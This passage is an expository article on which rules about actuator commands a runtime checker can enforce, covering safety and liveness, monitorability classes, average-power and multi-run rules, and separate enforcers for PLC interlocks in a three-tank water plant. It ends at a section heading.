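# Which rules on physical commands a runtime checker can enforce

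## Safety, liveness and what a local checker sees

A runtime checker for physical commands is a device or program that sits between a controller and an actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake. The controller works out what the machine should do next and sends a command, which the checker passes, blocks or changes before it reaches the actuator. One advantage of this arrangement is that a checker with a short list of rules may be small enough to get right, even when the controller is far too complicated to verify in full.

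How much a runtime checker can guarantee depends on the rules. It can enforce some of them using only the commands that have already passed through it. For others it has to reason some way into the future, and for many of the rules people care about most it needs a description of the machine and its surroundings that someone has to write and trust. The theory that classifies rules this way dates from the 1970s and 1980s and was developed for computer programs. It applies quite well to motors, but a machine's state is outside the computer, so other software can't read it directly as it can a program's state.

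### One loop, three records

A controller issues a command, meaning one instruction to an actuator at one moment, such as a torque, a speed or a valve position. The checker receives the command and forwards it, forwards something else, or forwards nothing. The actuator then drives the plant, which is the physical process under control, such as a robot arm, a tank of water or a car on a road. Sensors measure the plant and send readings back to the controller and, usually, to the checker, and the loop repeats. A local checker sits at the actuator and has only the commands and readings that reach it, plus any model its makers stored in it.

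A trace is the record of this loop over time, with one entry per clock tick. In the theory, traces are infinite because nobody knows in advance when a machine will stop. If it does stop, the last entry repeats forever. A property is a set of infinite traces, the ones it allows, and a rule is a statement of a property in words or a formula. These definitions leave open the important question of what an entry contains.

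The simplest trace contains only commands. A more detailed one also contains sensor readings. The most detailed contains commands and the true physical state, such as the arm's actual position or the amount of water in the tank. No device in the loop ever has access to this last trace, though it is usually the one that matters to the people nearby.

*A Separation Principle for Embedded System Interfacing*, by Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, uses the four-variable model of Parnas and Madey. The paper's loop has no checker, but one is easy to add. Monitored variables are the physical quantities of interest in the plant, and input variables are the digital versions that reach the software. The software sets output variables, which the hardware turns into physical controlled variables. Neither conversion is exact. In the paper's example, an analogue-to-digital converter has an accuracy of ±0.5 volts,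 so when the true voltage is 2.5 the software may receive 2, 2.5 or 3. A record of readings therefore doesn't determine the physical state, nor does a record of commands determine what the actuators did.

Take the rule "torque stays below 50 Nm" (newton-metres), as a limit on the torque that the controller asks for. This is a rule on commands alone, and a checker can apply it with one comparison. "No collision" is a rule on the true physical state. It allows the traces in which the arm never hits anything, and no command appears anywhere in that description. Is 30 Nm a collision? That depends on where the arm is, how fast it is moving and who is standing next to it. Something has to connect the command to the contact, and that something is an environment model: a description of how the plant and everything around it may respond to commands. (Carrying a rule on states over to a rule on commands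 is a derivation in its own right, with assumptions of its own.)

People who write software requirements ran into the same gap long ago. Pamela Zave, looking back on "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", her 1997 paper with Michael Jackson, puts its lesson strongly when she says that the environment is the only thing that matters in requirements. The paper distinguishes requirements, specifications and domain knowledge. In these terms, "no collision" is a requirement, a torque limit is a specification, and the environment model is the domain knowledge needed to argue that the torque limit prevents collisions.

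The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 shows how a record of commands can differ from what physically happened. A feedwater pump failed, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened but then failed to close. According to Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, the valve discharged water for more than two hours while the control-room instruments indicated that it was shut. The operators didn't replace the lost water, and the upper part of the core was uncovered and overheated. The plant had added an indicator light for this valve after the valve stuck open a year earlier. But the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the record of commands alone showed no fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed this problem in *Task II.D*, which called on plants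 to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room.

### Safety, liveness and guarantee properties

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". In the paper's running example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer, while termination of a program is a liveness property. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he was generalising two older notions, roughly that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. He did so because few of the algorithms he worked on were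 supposed to stop; most controllers are not supposed to stop either.

The formal definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Write σ for an infinite trace and σᵢ for its first i entries. A property P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

In other words, every trace that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already breaks it, whatever comes later. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix. For the torque limit, the commands 20, 35, 52 form a bad prefix, even if every later command is zero.

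P is a liveness property if:

for every finite trace α there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes. For example, an arm that has moved for a week without resting hasn't violated "the arm eventually returns to its rest position", because it may still do so later. Alpern and Schneider also point out that the bad thing in a safety property has to happen at an identifiable point, while the good thing in a liveness property can be an infinite collection of events, as in "the lubrication pump runs again and again, forever".

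Safety and liveness have technical meanings here that differ from their everyday ones. "The coolant valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, even though lives may depend on it. Adding a deadline, as in "the coolant valve opens within two seconds of the alarm", makes it a safety property, because a record in which the valve stays shut for more than two seconds after the alarm is a bad prefix. A machine can also satisfy most safety properties without being useful. Lamport (2025) remarks in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a program that does nothing satisfies most of them. A motor would too if its checker blocked every command.

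Definitions of safety differ slightly, and the difference matters more for actuators than for programs. Lamport's 1984 formal definition assumes that repeating an entry in a trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the property. If a watchdog circuit shuts the machine down unless a signal flips at every tick, the commands must satisfy the rule "the signal differs in any two successive entries", which a repeated entry violates. Alpern and Schneider give essentially this rule as an example of a property they think should count as safety, and note that it meets their definition but not Lamport's. Their definition fits commands on a clock better, because a repeated entry there means that time has passed.

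The complement of a safety property, the set of traces it forbids, is a guarantee property, also known as a co-safety property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a characterisation that mirrors the one for safety: whenever a trace satisfies a guarantee property, some finite beginning of it confirms this, whatever follows. "The valve opens at some point" is an example, because monitoring can stop once the valve opens.

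That example is a liveness property too, and Amjad and colleagues observe that guarantee could be another way to formalize Lamport's "something must happen". But some liveness properties aren't guarantee properties. For example, no finite record can confirm that the lubrication pump will run again and again forever. "The valve opens within five ticks" is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, because five ticks with the valve shut refute it, which also makes it a safety property. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that allows every trace. A finer classification, into kinds of monitorable property, deals with how often a checker can reach a final verdict that a property holds or is violated.

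Formulas make such rules less ambiguous, and the usual notation is linear temporal logic, a logic of statements about traces. Four of its operators cover most rules on actuators:

- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later tick. The torque limit is □(torque < 50).
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later tick, as in ◇(valve open).
- ○p, "next p": p holds at the next tick. The rule □(stop pressed → ○(motor command = 0)) requires that whenever someone presses the stop button, the command at the following tick is zero.
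- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later tick, and p holds at every tick before that. With (press idle) U (guard closed), a metal press has to stay idle until its guard closes.

These operators can be combined. For example, □◇(pump on) means that the pump runs again and again. In the standard reading, which Amjad and colleagues also use, p U q requires q to happen eventually. So (press idle) U (guard closed) is false if the guard never closes, even if the press stays idle throughout.

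### Splitting a rule in two

An "until" rule is usually neither a safety property nor a liveness property, because it also promises that the awaited event will happen. For a tank with an inlet valve, one such rule is "the valve stays under 80% open until the tank is full, and the tank does fill", or (valve < 80) U full. If the valve positions run 40, 60, 85 while the tank is still filling, they form a bad prefix, so the rule isn't a liveness property. If the valve stays at 60 forever and the tank never fills, perhaps because of a leak, the trace breaks the rule without containing a bad prefix, so the rule isn't a safety property.

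Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof starts from the safety closure of a property P, written P̄, which is the set of traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in P. P̄ is the smallest safety property that contains P. A checker that looks only for bad prefixes of P is in effect checking P̄.

Let L be the set of all traces except those that lie in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is P, because L leaves out exactly the traces that P̄ adds to P. L is also a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, since L contains P. If α has no continuation in P, it is a bad prefix of P, so all its continuations lie outside P̄ and are therefore in L.

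(Alpern and Schneider do the last step with topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. Amjad and colleagues come at the theorem from the other side: they split every property into the union of a guarantee property and the complement of a liveness property, and then take complements. They checked their proofs mechanically with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.)

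For the tank, P̄ contains the traces in which the valve stays under 80% until the tank is full, and also those in which the valve stays under 80% forever and the tank never fills. So the closure keeps the limit on the valve but drops the requirement that the tank eventually fill. The proof's L contains every trace in which the tank eventually fills or the valve ever reaches 80%. The second condition admits a trace in which the valve jumps fully open at the third tick and the tank stays empty, but P̄ already excludes that trace. The construction yields the weakest liveness property whose intersection with P̄ is P. The more natural choice, ◇full, works just as well, and Alpern and Schneider use it when they split "until".

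A local checker can uphold the limit by refusing any valve command of 80% or more until a level sensor reports a full tank. It needs the sensor because it can't determine from the commands alone when the limit ends, and a faulty sensor may end the limit too soon. The checker can do much less to enforce the promise. If the controller sends "0% open" at every tick forever, the tank stays empty, but each command is legal, so the checker never has grounds to object. If someone has turned off the water main, no valve command will fill the tank.

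The safety-liveness split is useful because its safety part, the closure, is the strongest safety property that follows from a rule. The closure therefore contains everything in the rule that a finite record could ever refute. A split isn't useful just because it exists. The same paper by Alpern and Schneider also proves that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as entries can take at least two values, and that result doesn't help anyone build a checker.

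### Detecting, preventing, certifying

Detecting a violation means establishing from the record so far that it has happened. Preventing one means acting so that it doesn't happen. Certifying a system means showing that no trace it can produce will ever contain one. Detection and prevention are easy to confuse, partly because they nearly coincide for rules on commands alone. The checker receives the 52 Nm command before the motor does, so it can work out that 52 would complete a bad prefix and send 49 instead. A checker that blocks, replaces, delays or inserts commands in this way is an enforcer.

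For rules on the physical state, a checker may be able to detect a violation but not prevent it. A contact switch on a robot's bumper may detect every collision with no false alarms, but it can't prevent any of them, because a movement of the plant completes the bad prefix, and that movement is over by the time the reading arrives. An earlier warning helps only if some command can still prevent the violation. A car can be in a doomed state, where it hasn't hit the wall yet but is already going too fast to stop in time.

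Patcas and colleagues define two related properties, though for designing hardware interfaces rather than runtime checkers. A requirement is observable through a set of sensors if their readings retain enough information to meet it, assuming any physical outcome could be produced at will. It is controllable through a set of actuators if they are precise enough to meet it, assuming perfect knowledge of the monitored quantities. Working software needs both properties, and neither implies the other. Together they are sufficient if the requirement allows exactly one outcome for each true value and the hardware is exact, so that each true value gives one reading and each command produces one outcome. They may not be sufficient if the requirement allows some tolerance.

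Software can sometimes enforce a rule despite a poor sensor or an imprecise valve, but not despite both. Suppose a tank is either low or high, and the rule allows a valve position of 40% or 50% when it is low and 50% or 60% when it is high. If the sensor can't tell low from high but the valve goes exactly where it is commanded, the software can command 50% every time. If the sensor is perfect but the valve takes only two commands, one that moves it unpredictably to 40% or 50% and one that moves it unpredictably to 50% or 60%, the software can send the first when the tank is low and the second when it is high. With both the poor sensor and the imprecise valve, no software can guarantee that the rule is met, because either command might put the valve in a position the rule forbids.

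Certifying differs from enforcing because it concerns all possible traces, not just the one the machine produces. An enforcer may prevent every violation for ten years without anyone having certified it. Lamport's 1977 method for safety properties rests on an invariant, a statement that is true in every state of every execution. For a buffer with room for b messages, the invariant is that the number of messages n satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The proof shows that a suitable statement holds at the start, and that any step from a state in which it holds leads to another such state. Lamport's retrospective adds that the second part must cover even states the program can never reach, provided the statement holds in them. Ten years of clean records therefore don't establish the second part. A statement that meets both conditions is now called an inductive invariant.

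An invariant describes a single state, but many rules depend on history. Lamport's retrospective handles such rules by adding variables, since any safety property becomes an invariant with enough of them. In an example from his book, a variable x must equal 1 before it may equal 2. An added true-or-false variable y records whether x has been 1, so the current value of y is enough to decide whether x may become 2. Similarly, a checker needs only one bit of memory to enforce the rule that a press may close only after its guard has closed at least once.

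Examining the checker is enough to certify the torque limit. If its output is below 50 Nm for every input, and nothing else can send commands to the motor, then □(torque < 50) holds with any controller, including a broken or hostile one. The proof doesn't involve the plant. A proof of "no collision" needs an environment model, because the step from one state to the next includes everything that the arm, and anyone near it, might do between two ticks. The conclusion then holds only in surroundings that behave as the model allows.

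## Which command rules can be decided from a finite record

A checker only ever has a finite record to work from, and for many rules that record leaves the answer open. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a running system against a rule, therefore uses three verdicts instead of two. In the scheme that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart described for linear temporal logic, the verdict on a finite record u is

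- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the rule;
- false, if every infinite continuation of u violates it;
- not yet known, written "?", if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A record is a good prefix if its verdict is "true" and a bad prefix if its verdict is "false". Both verdicts are final, because every continuation of an extended record is also a continuation of the original.

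One example is the rule that a metal press stays idle until its guard closes, written (press idle) U (guard closed). While the press is idle and the guard is open, the verdict is "?". If the guard closes, the verdict becomes "true" and the checker can stop. If the press moves while the guard is still open, the verdict becomes "false". A machine with three states, one per verdict, can check this rule.

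Compound rules are harder because the verdicts on the parts don't determine the verdict on the whole. Before the first tick, "the valve is open at some point" and "the valve is shut at some point" both have the verdict "?". Joining them with "or" makes a rule that is already true, since the valve is always either open or shut. But "the valve is open at some point, or the pump starts at some point" also joins two "?" rules, and its verdict is "?".

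Formula progression is one way around this. After each entry, it rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The press rule stays the same after an idle tick with the guard open, and becomes "true" once the guard closes. Amjad and colleagues proved that this method finds every final verdict as soon as the record determines it, provided that the program can recognise when a rewritten rule has become trivially true or impossible. Recognising this can take a lot of computation, and a simplifier that does less may miss some verdicts.

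Another method uses the safety closure, the strongest safety property that a rule implies. In *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) run two finite-state machines side by side, one for the closure of the rule and one for the closure of its negation. A machine gets stuck when no continuation of the record is in its closure. The verdict is "false" if the rule's machine gets stuck and "true" if the negation's machine does.

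### Records that no later entry can settle

The verdict "?" covers two situations. A later entry may still decide whether the rule is satisfied or violated, as the next entry may for the press rule. But for some rules, the record can be an ugly prefix, which means that no finite continuation of it is good or bad, so no later entry can decide the verdict.

Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, gives an example that fits a machine with two modes. Suppose the machine must start in automatic mode and its pump must run infinitely often from the next tick on. If the machine starts in manual mode, the verdict is "false" immediately. If it starts in automatic mode, the verdict is "?" forever, because the pump can always start again or stop for good. In the checker's state diagram, this appears as what Bauer calls a "?-trap", a state with output "?" from which no path leads to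 "true" or "false".

A rule is monitorable, roughly, if watching for a verdict on it is worthwhile. People disagree about what that requires, and Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, note that several competing definitions are in use. The main ones are:

- Weak monitorability: at least one good or bad prefix exists.
- Monitorability in the sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, or BLS monitorability: no ugly prefix exists, so after every finite record some continuation still leads to a final verdict.
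- Strong monitorability: every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix, so a final verdict always arrives.

"Monitorable" on its own usually means BLS monitorable. Pnueli and Zaks are often cited for the definition, but they defined monitorability relative to a particular record. A rule is monitorable in their sense if some continuation of that record leads to a verdict. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that requiring this for at least one record gives weak monitorability, while requiring it for every record gives BLS monitorability. Different authors have credited Pnueli and Zaks with each version.

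### How the classes fit together

Amjad and colleagues ordered these classes by inclusion and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL. Every strongly monitorable property is both a safety and a guarantee property. Safety properties, guarantee properties and their finite Boolean combinations, called obligation properties, are BLS monitorable, and every BLS monitorable property is weakly monitorable. However, some BLS monitorable properties aren't obligation properties, and some weakly monitorable properties aren't BLS monitorable.

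A rule is strongly monitorable, meaning that every trace gets a final verdict, exactly when it is both a safety rule and a guarantee rule. Safety means that every violation has a bad prefix, and guarantee means that every fulfilment has a good prefix. Since every trace either violates or fulfils the rule, together the two conditions amount to a verdict on every trace. "The valve opens within five ticks" is one such rule. If each entry can take only finitely many values, as digital commands and readings do, every strongly monitorable rule has a fixed horizon, a number n such that n ticks settle it on every trace. Otherwise there would be undecided records of every length. Some first entry would begin infinitely many of them, some second entry would continue infinitely many of those, and so on. The infinite trace built this way would never get a verdict, which contradicts strong monitorability.

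Safety properties are BLS monitorable. If all continuations of a finite record satisfy the rule, the record is already good. Otherwise, some continuation violates the rule. Because the rule is a safety property, that trace has a bad prefix, which the checker reaches by following the trace far enough. The same argument works for guarantee properties if we swap "satisfy" with "violate" and "good" with "bad".

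Negating a monitorable rule only swaps its "true" and "false" verdicts, so the negation is also monitorable. If A and B are monitorable, so is "A and B", because any finite record can be extended until A has a verdict. If that verdict is "false", the whole rule is false. If it is "true", the record can be extended further until B has a verdict, which then decides the whole rule. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not", so it also preserves monitorability. This argument works for any finite number of rules but not for infinitely many. For example, "the pump runs at least i times" is monitorable for each i, but the conjunction of all these rules requires the pump to run infinitely often, which no finite record can decide.

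Some counterexamples show where the classes differ:

- "The motor stays idle or slow until the guard closes, and the guard does close, or else the motor stays idle forever." This is BLS monitorable, but it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. A motor that runs slowly forever beside an open guard breaks the rule without ever producing a bad prefix. A motor that stays idle forever satisfies it without ever producing a good one.
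- "The pump runs again and again, or someone decommissions the machine at some point." This is BLS monitorable, because decommissioning is always possible and would confirm the rule. But it isn't a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties.
- "The brake is on at the second tick, or the pump runs again and again." This is only weakly monitorable. If the brake is on at the second tick, the record is good. If it is off, the record is ugly from then on.

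The brake rule also shows why weak monitorability is an awkward standard for a rule book. A second rule, "the brake is off at the second tick, or the pump runs again and again", is also weakly monitorable. But the brake can't be both on and off at the second tick, so the two rules together require the pump to run again and again. No finite record can decide whether that requirement is met, even though some finite records decide each rule alone.

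### Eight rules classified

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes an exercise in deciding which of eight formulas are safety, guarantee (there called co-safety) or monitorable properties. The table restates each formula as a rule on an actuator and uses "monitorable" in the BLS sense.

| Rule | Formula | Safety or guarantee? | Monitorable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
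| Torque stays below its limit | □p | Safety | Yes | One entry at or above the limit refutes it |
| The valve opens at some point | ◇p | Guarantee | Yes | The first opening confirms it |
| The brake is on at the second tick | ○p | Both | Yes | The second entry settles it either way |
| The pump runs again and again | □◇p | Neither | No | After any record, the pump may keep running or never run again |
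| From some tick on, the heater stays off | ◇□p | Neither | No | After any record, the heater may stay off or keep coming back on |
| The pump runs at the second tick, or it runs again and again | ○p ∨ □◇p | Neither | No | If the pump is off at the second tick, only "again and again" is left |
| The press stays idle until its guard closes, and the guard does close | p U r | Guarantee | Yes | The guard's closing confirms it; earlier movement refutes it |
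| The relief valve opens at some point, or pressure stays normal forever | ◇p ∨ □r | Neither | Yes | An opening would confirm it, and one is always still possible |

These answers assume, as Bollig does, that any sequence of entries can occur, so the checker can't rule out a continuation as physically impossible. A model of the machine can exclude some continuations and so let the checker reach more verdicts. The answers also assume that the checker receives every entry in order. But Ferguson and colleagues mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones can produce spurious readings. Lost entries affect some verdicts more than others. If the record shows the valve opening, the valve has opened, even if other entries are missing. But if the entry for the opening is lost, a checker may wrongly conclude that the valve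 stayed shut past its deadline.

### Every stop request is eventually obeyed

One natural rule for a motor is □(stop requested → ◇(motor stopped)), or "every stop request is eventually obeyed". A checker cannot decide this rule from any finite record, although it looks like a good example of a safety requirement.

Let u be any finite record. Continue it with the motor stopped at every later tick. Every request in u is then followed by a stop, as is every later request, so this trace satisfies the rule. Now continue u with a stop request at the next tick and the motor running forever after. This trace violates the rule. Since u has continuations of both kinds, it is neither good nor bad. That holds for every u, so every finite record is ugly and the rule isn't even weakly monitorable. If a motor ignores a stop request for an hour, a checker for this rule has nothing final to report. (A deadline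 for obeying the request turns the rule into a safety property.)

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a version with provisional verdicts. When the final verdict is still "?", the checker reports "presumably true" if the record would satisfy the rule if it ended there, and "presumably false" otherwise. For the stop rule, this is "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" otherwise, which might be useful on an operator's display. But the provisional verdict can be arbitrary. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, a lamp that should be on infinitely often flashes on and off correctly, and the provisional verdict changes with every flash.

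### Why "monitorable" is not enough

A checker that guards an actuator needs to be able to return "false", but some monitorable rules never allow that verdict. The relief-valve rule in the table is monitorable, but it has no bad prefixes because the valve may always open later. A checker could confirm that this rule was satisfied but never raise an alarm. Peled and Havelund's *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* gives algorithms that determine, both before the checker starts and while it runs, which verdicts it can return.

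Diekert and colleagues point out a stranger weakness in the definition, which is that any rule becomes monitorable if the set of possible entries grows. Suppose a pump accepts only the commands "on" and "off", and the rule is that it runs again and again. Now add a third command, "error", and count any trace containing it as a violation. The rule becomes monitorable, because an "error" command after any record would violate it. But if the controller never sends "error", checking for it gives no information about the pump.

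A checker can also meet the formal definition of a monitor and still miss most violations. In a rule adapted from another of their examples, a press must home for exactly a thousand ticks, stroke once, home again, and never make two strokes in a row. A three-state device that watches only for two strokes in a row counts as a monitor for the whole rule, even though it would miss a premature stroke at tick 500.

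Aceto and colleagues avoid these problems by classifying rules according to what their monitors guarantee. A monitor is sound if its verdicts are never wrong, and violation-complete if it rejects every trace that breaks the rule. The rules that have a sound and violation-complete monitor are exactly the safety properties. Requiring such a monitor seems a better standard than BLS monitorability for a device meant to catch every bad command sequence. The rule "the drill never overheats, and it eventually reaches its depth" is BLS monitorable, but while a monitor can catch every overheating, it can't catch a drill that runs forever without reaching its depth.

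### The cost of finding out

A person can work out by hand whether a short rule, like those in the table, is monitorable. Longer rules require a program, and the difficulty depends on how the rule is written. One common form is a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Deciding whether a rule in this form is monitorable is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the input size, and the known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

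Diekert and colleagues sketch a method that uses the set of states a nondeterministic automaton could be in after a given record. For each set that some record can produce, a program searches for a set reachable from it from which the automaton accepts either every continuation or none. If the program finds one each time, the rule is monitorable. There may be exponentially many sets, but the program checks them one at a time, so it needs little memory.

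Formulas of linear temporal logic can be exponentially shorter than the smallest equivalent automaton. Translating the formula into an automaton and applying the same method gives an upper bound of EXPSPACE, or exponential memory, for formulas about the present and future. The best known lower bound is much weaker, at PSPACE-hardness. Bauer claimed in 2010 that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete for formulas too, but Diekert and colleagues treated the question as open five years later, and Bollig still gives the same two bounds. Some caution is reasonable because researchers had also believed that PSPACE was enough to decide whether a formula expresses a liveness property, and that problem turned out to be EXPSPACE-complete, although the proof doesn't carry over to monitorability.

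A designer can check the rule once and build the monitor before the machine runs. The monitor then needs only one state change per tick. Its size can be up to doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) reports that this bound is tight. But the worst case may not be typical. Existing tools built monitors for all 97 formulas in the benchmark the paper used, which covered common patterns. Monitorability was a more serious obstacle than size. Of the 97 formulas, 54 were monitorable both in ordinary temporal logic and in the paper's multi-valued variant, while others were monitorable only in the variant.

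### If someone may switch the machine off

Everything so far assumes that traces are infinite and that a stopped machine repeats its last entry forever. Aceto and colleagues also allow finite traces. A checker then can't assume that another entry is coming, which changes the classification quite a lot.

When finite records count as complete traces, the only strongly monitorable rules, those a monitor can decide on every trace, are the one that allows everything and the one that allows nothing. The empty record, from a machine switched off before its first tick, is then a complete trace, so the monitor has to judge it before anything has happened. Its verdict is final and therefore also applies to every longer trace. If the rule allows the empty trace, the monitor must accept every trace, and if the rule forbids it, the monitor must reject every trace.

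Suppose the rule is "the valve opens within five ticks" and the power goes off after two ticks with the valve still shut. If this counts as a violation, the rule is not a safety property, because the two-tick record violates it but a longer record with the same start could satisfy it. If it doesn't count as a violation, the rule is a safety property but not a guarantee property. A designer who wants the checker to catch all violations should choose the wording "the valve does not stay shut for five ticks", so that an early shutdown is not a violation. The torque limit doesn't have this problem, because any entry at or above the limit violates it whether or not the record continues.

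A checker can decide more rules if it can observe the end of the trace. Aceto and colleagues note that when all traces are finite and their ends are observable, every property is monitorable. For example, if a motor's log ends with a power-off entry while a stop request is still waiting, the request was never obeyed. That verdict may help an investigator, but it comes too late to affect the motor.

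### Average power

Limits on average power look like limits on torque, but they can behave very differently. Suppose a motor can draw anything from 0 to 10 kW, and the rule is that its long-run average stays at or below 2 kW. After n ticks, let S be the sum of the power readings. If the motor then draws a constant c kW for m more ticks, the average is

(S + mc) / (n + m),

which approaches c as m grows. The effect of S fades away. Whatever the motor has done so far, its long-run average may still turn out to be any value from 0 to 10 kW. A motor that has drawn 10 kW for a year hasn't violated the rule, and every finite record is ugly.

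A finite record can show that an average-power limit has been broken if the limit applies to a fixed window. Suppose the checker takes one reading per second and the average over any 60 consecutive readings must be at most 2 kW. As soon as 60 consecutive readings add up to more than 120 kW, the record is a bad prefix, so this rule is a safety property. The checker needs to store only the last 60 readings and their total. The window rule also implies the long-run rule, because a trace that averages at most 2 kW in every minute can't average more than that in the long run. However, it forbids some traces that the long-run rule allows, such as one with a single minute at 3 kW and low power from then on.

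In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) extend safety and co-safety to properties that assign each trace a number instead of true or false. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that tracks every value still possible after each entry. A quantitative property is safe if, whenever a claim that the value is at least v is wrong, some finite record rules it out. It is co-safe if the same holds for claims that the value is at most v.

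For example, the shortest response time to a request is safe, because after one quick response it can never be longer than that. The longest response time is co-safe, because one slow response permanently limits how low it can be. A finite record cannot rule out any value for the average response time, from zero to infinity. A checker can therefore never catch a violation of a rule that a brake must respond within 0.2 seconds on average, but it can if the limit applies to the slowest response.

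Some totals over an infinite trace can be predicted from a finite record. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that discounted sums, in which each tick counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, are both safe and co-safe. A long enough record determines such a sum to any desired precision, because all later ticks together carry very little weight. But discounting gives the most weight to the machine's earliest behaviour, which is seldom the purpose of a power limit.

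### Rules that compare several runs

Other rules compare one trace with another. For example, a rule might require an infusion pump to send the same commands in any two runs with the same sensor readings. A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. But if Monday's run delivers 5 ml and Tuesday's delivers 8 ml on identical readings, the two records together violate the rule.

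Rules of this kind are called hyperproperties, and many come from computer security, where they require that secret data not influence public outputs. For such rules, *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) defines an observation as a finite set of finite traces instead of a single one. Monitorability is then defined as before, except that it depends on whether a set of records, rather than a single record, can still grow into one that settles the rule. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that checking these rules takes more work because the checker has to evaluate new runs together with old ones, whereas a checker for an ordinary rule can usually discard a run after judging it.

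For the pump, two runs are enough to refute the rule, but no number of matching runs can confirm it, since the next one may differ. Without further knowledge of the pump, stored runs may neither confirm nor refute a rule that combines "for every run" with "there is some run". An example is "for every run in which the pump raises its dose, there is another run with the same readings in which it doesn't". If a stored run lacks such a partner, one may still appear later, and even if every stored run has a partner, the next run may not.

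In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) distinguish three ways runs can reach a checker: a fixed number in parallel, one after another up to a known limit, or one after another without limit. Deciding whether a rule can be monitored is PSPACE-complete in the first two cases. They show that it is also PSPACE-complete in the third case for rules that don't mix "every run" with "some run".

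The parallel case is the easiest to arrange at an actuator. If two redundant controllers send their commands to the same checker at every tick, the checker can treat each pair as one entry in a single trace. "The two commands never differ by more than 2%" is then an ordinary safety property, which the checker can test without storing earlier runs.

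## Interlocks in industrial controllers, and what an enforcer can do

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to its actuators, in a loop called the scan cycle. Many plants also have interlocks, rules that forbid a command under certain conditions, such as starting a pump when its tank is nearly empty. An interlock inside the controller's own program is only as reliable as that program, and someone with network or USB access to the PLC can often change the program. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) therefore put the rules in a separate enforcer with no internet or USB connection. Engineers can then update the controller without touching the enforcer.

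### A water plant with three tanks

The example is a simplified version of a small water treatment plant built for research. Two pumps fill tank 1 with raw water and treatment chemicals. A valve lets the water flow from tank 1 through a filter into tank 2, and from there it passes through a reverse-osmosis unit, which removes impurities. Water that meets the standard leaves the plant. The rest collects in tank 3, and pump 3 sends it back to the filter. Each tank has its own controller, and controller 2 sends controller 1 requests to open or close the valve between tanks 1 and 2.

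Pump 3 may be damaged if it runs while tank 3 is empty. To prevent this, an interlock keeps pump 3 off for w scan cycles, including the current one, whenever tank 3's level reading is low. The engineer chooses w to be smaller than the number of cycles the tank takes to fill while the pump is off. This rule on commands and readings is a safety property, because a start command during the w cycles completes a bad prefix. Choosing w requires knowing how fast water flows into the tank, so the rule contains an environment model consisting of one number. If water flows in more slowly than expected, the tank may still be low after w cycles, and the next low reading then starts another w cycles.

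Lanotte and colleagues write such rules in a language based on regular expressions. Each rule describes a finite number of complete scan cycles and then repeats, so any event that a rule requires to happen eventually has a deadline.

### From a rule to an enforcer

A program translates each rule into a finite-state machine, whose current state determines which actions the rule allows next. The enforcer then handles the controller's actions as follows:

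- If the rule allows the action, the enforcer passes it.
- If the rule doesn't allow it, the enforcer suppresses it.
- If the controller ends its scan cycle while the rule still requires something, the enforcer inserts the missing actions itself before letting the cycle end.

Suppose tank 3 is low and a faulty controller sends "pump on". The enforcer drops the command. If the controller then ends its cycle without sending "pump off", the enforcer sends it instead. These corrections take time, and a PLC stops with an error if a scan cycle exceeds a set limit. The theory therefore assumes that the controller needs less than half of that time, which leaves the enforcer enough time to complete a whole cycle on its own.

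The enforcer counts scan cycles by moving from state to state, so it gets larger as w grows. Lanotte and colleagues ran their enforcers on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Rules covering 1,000 scan cycles used 5% of a chip's resources, and rules covering 10,000 used 13%. The chips ran at 1 MHz and the controllers at 1 kHz or less, so the enforcers added very little delay.

### A rule that was too weak

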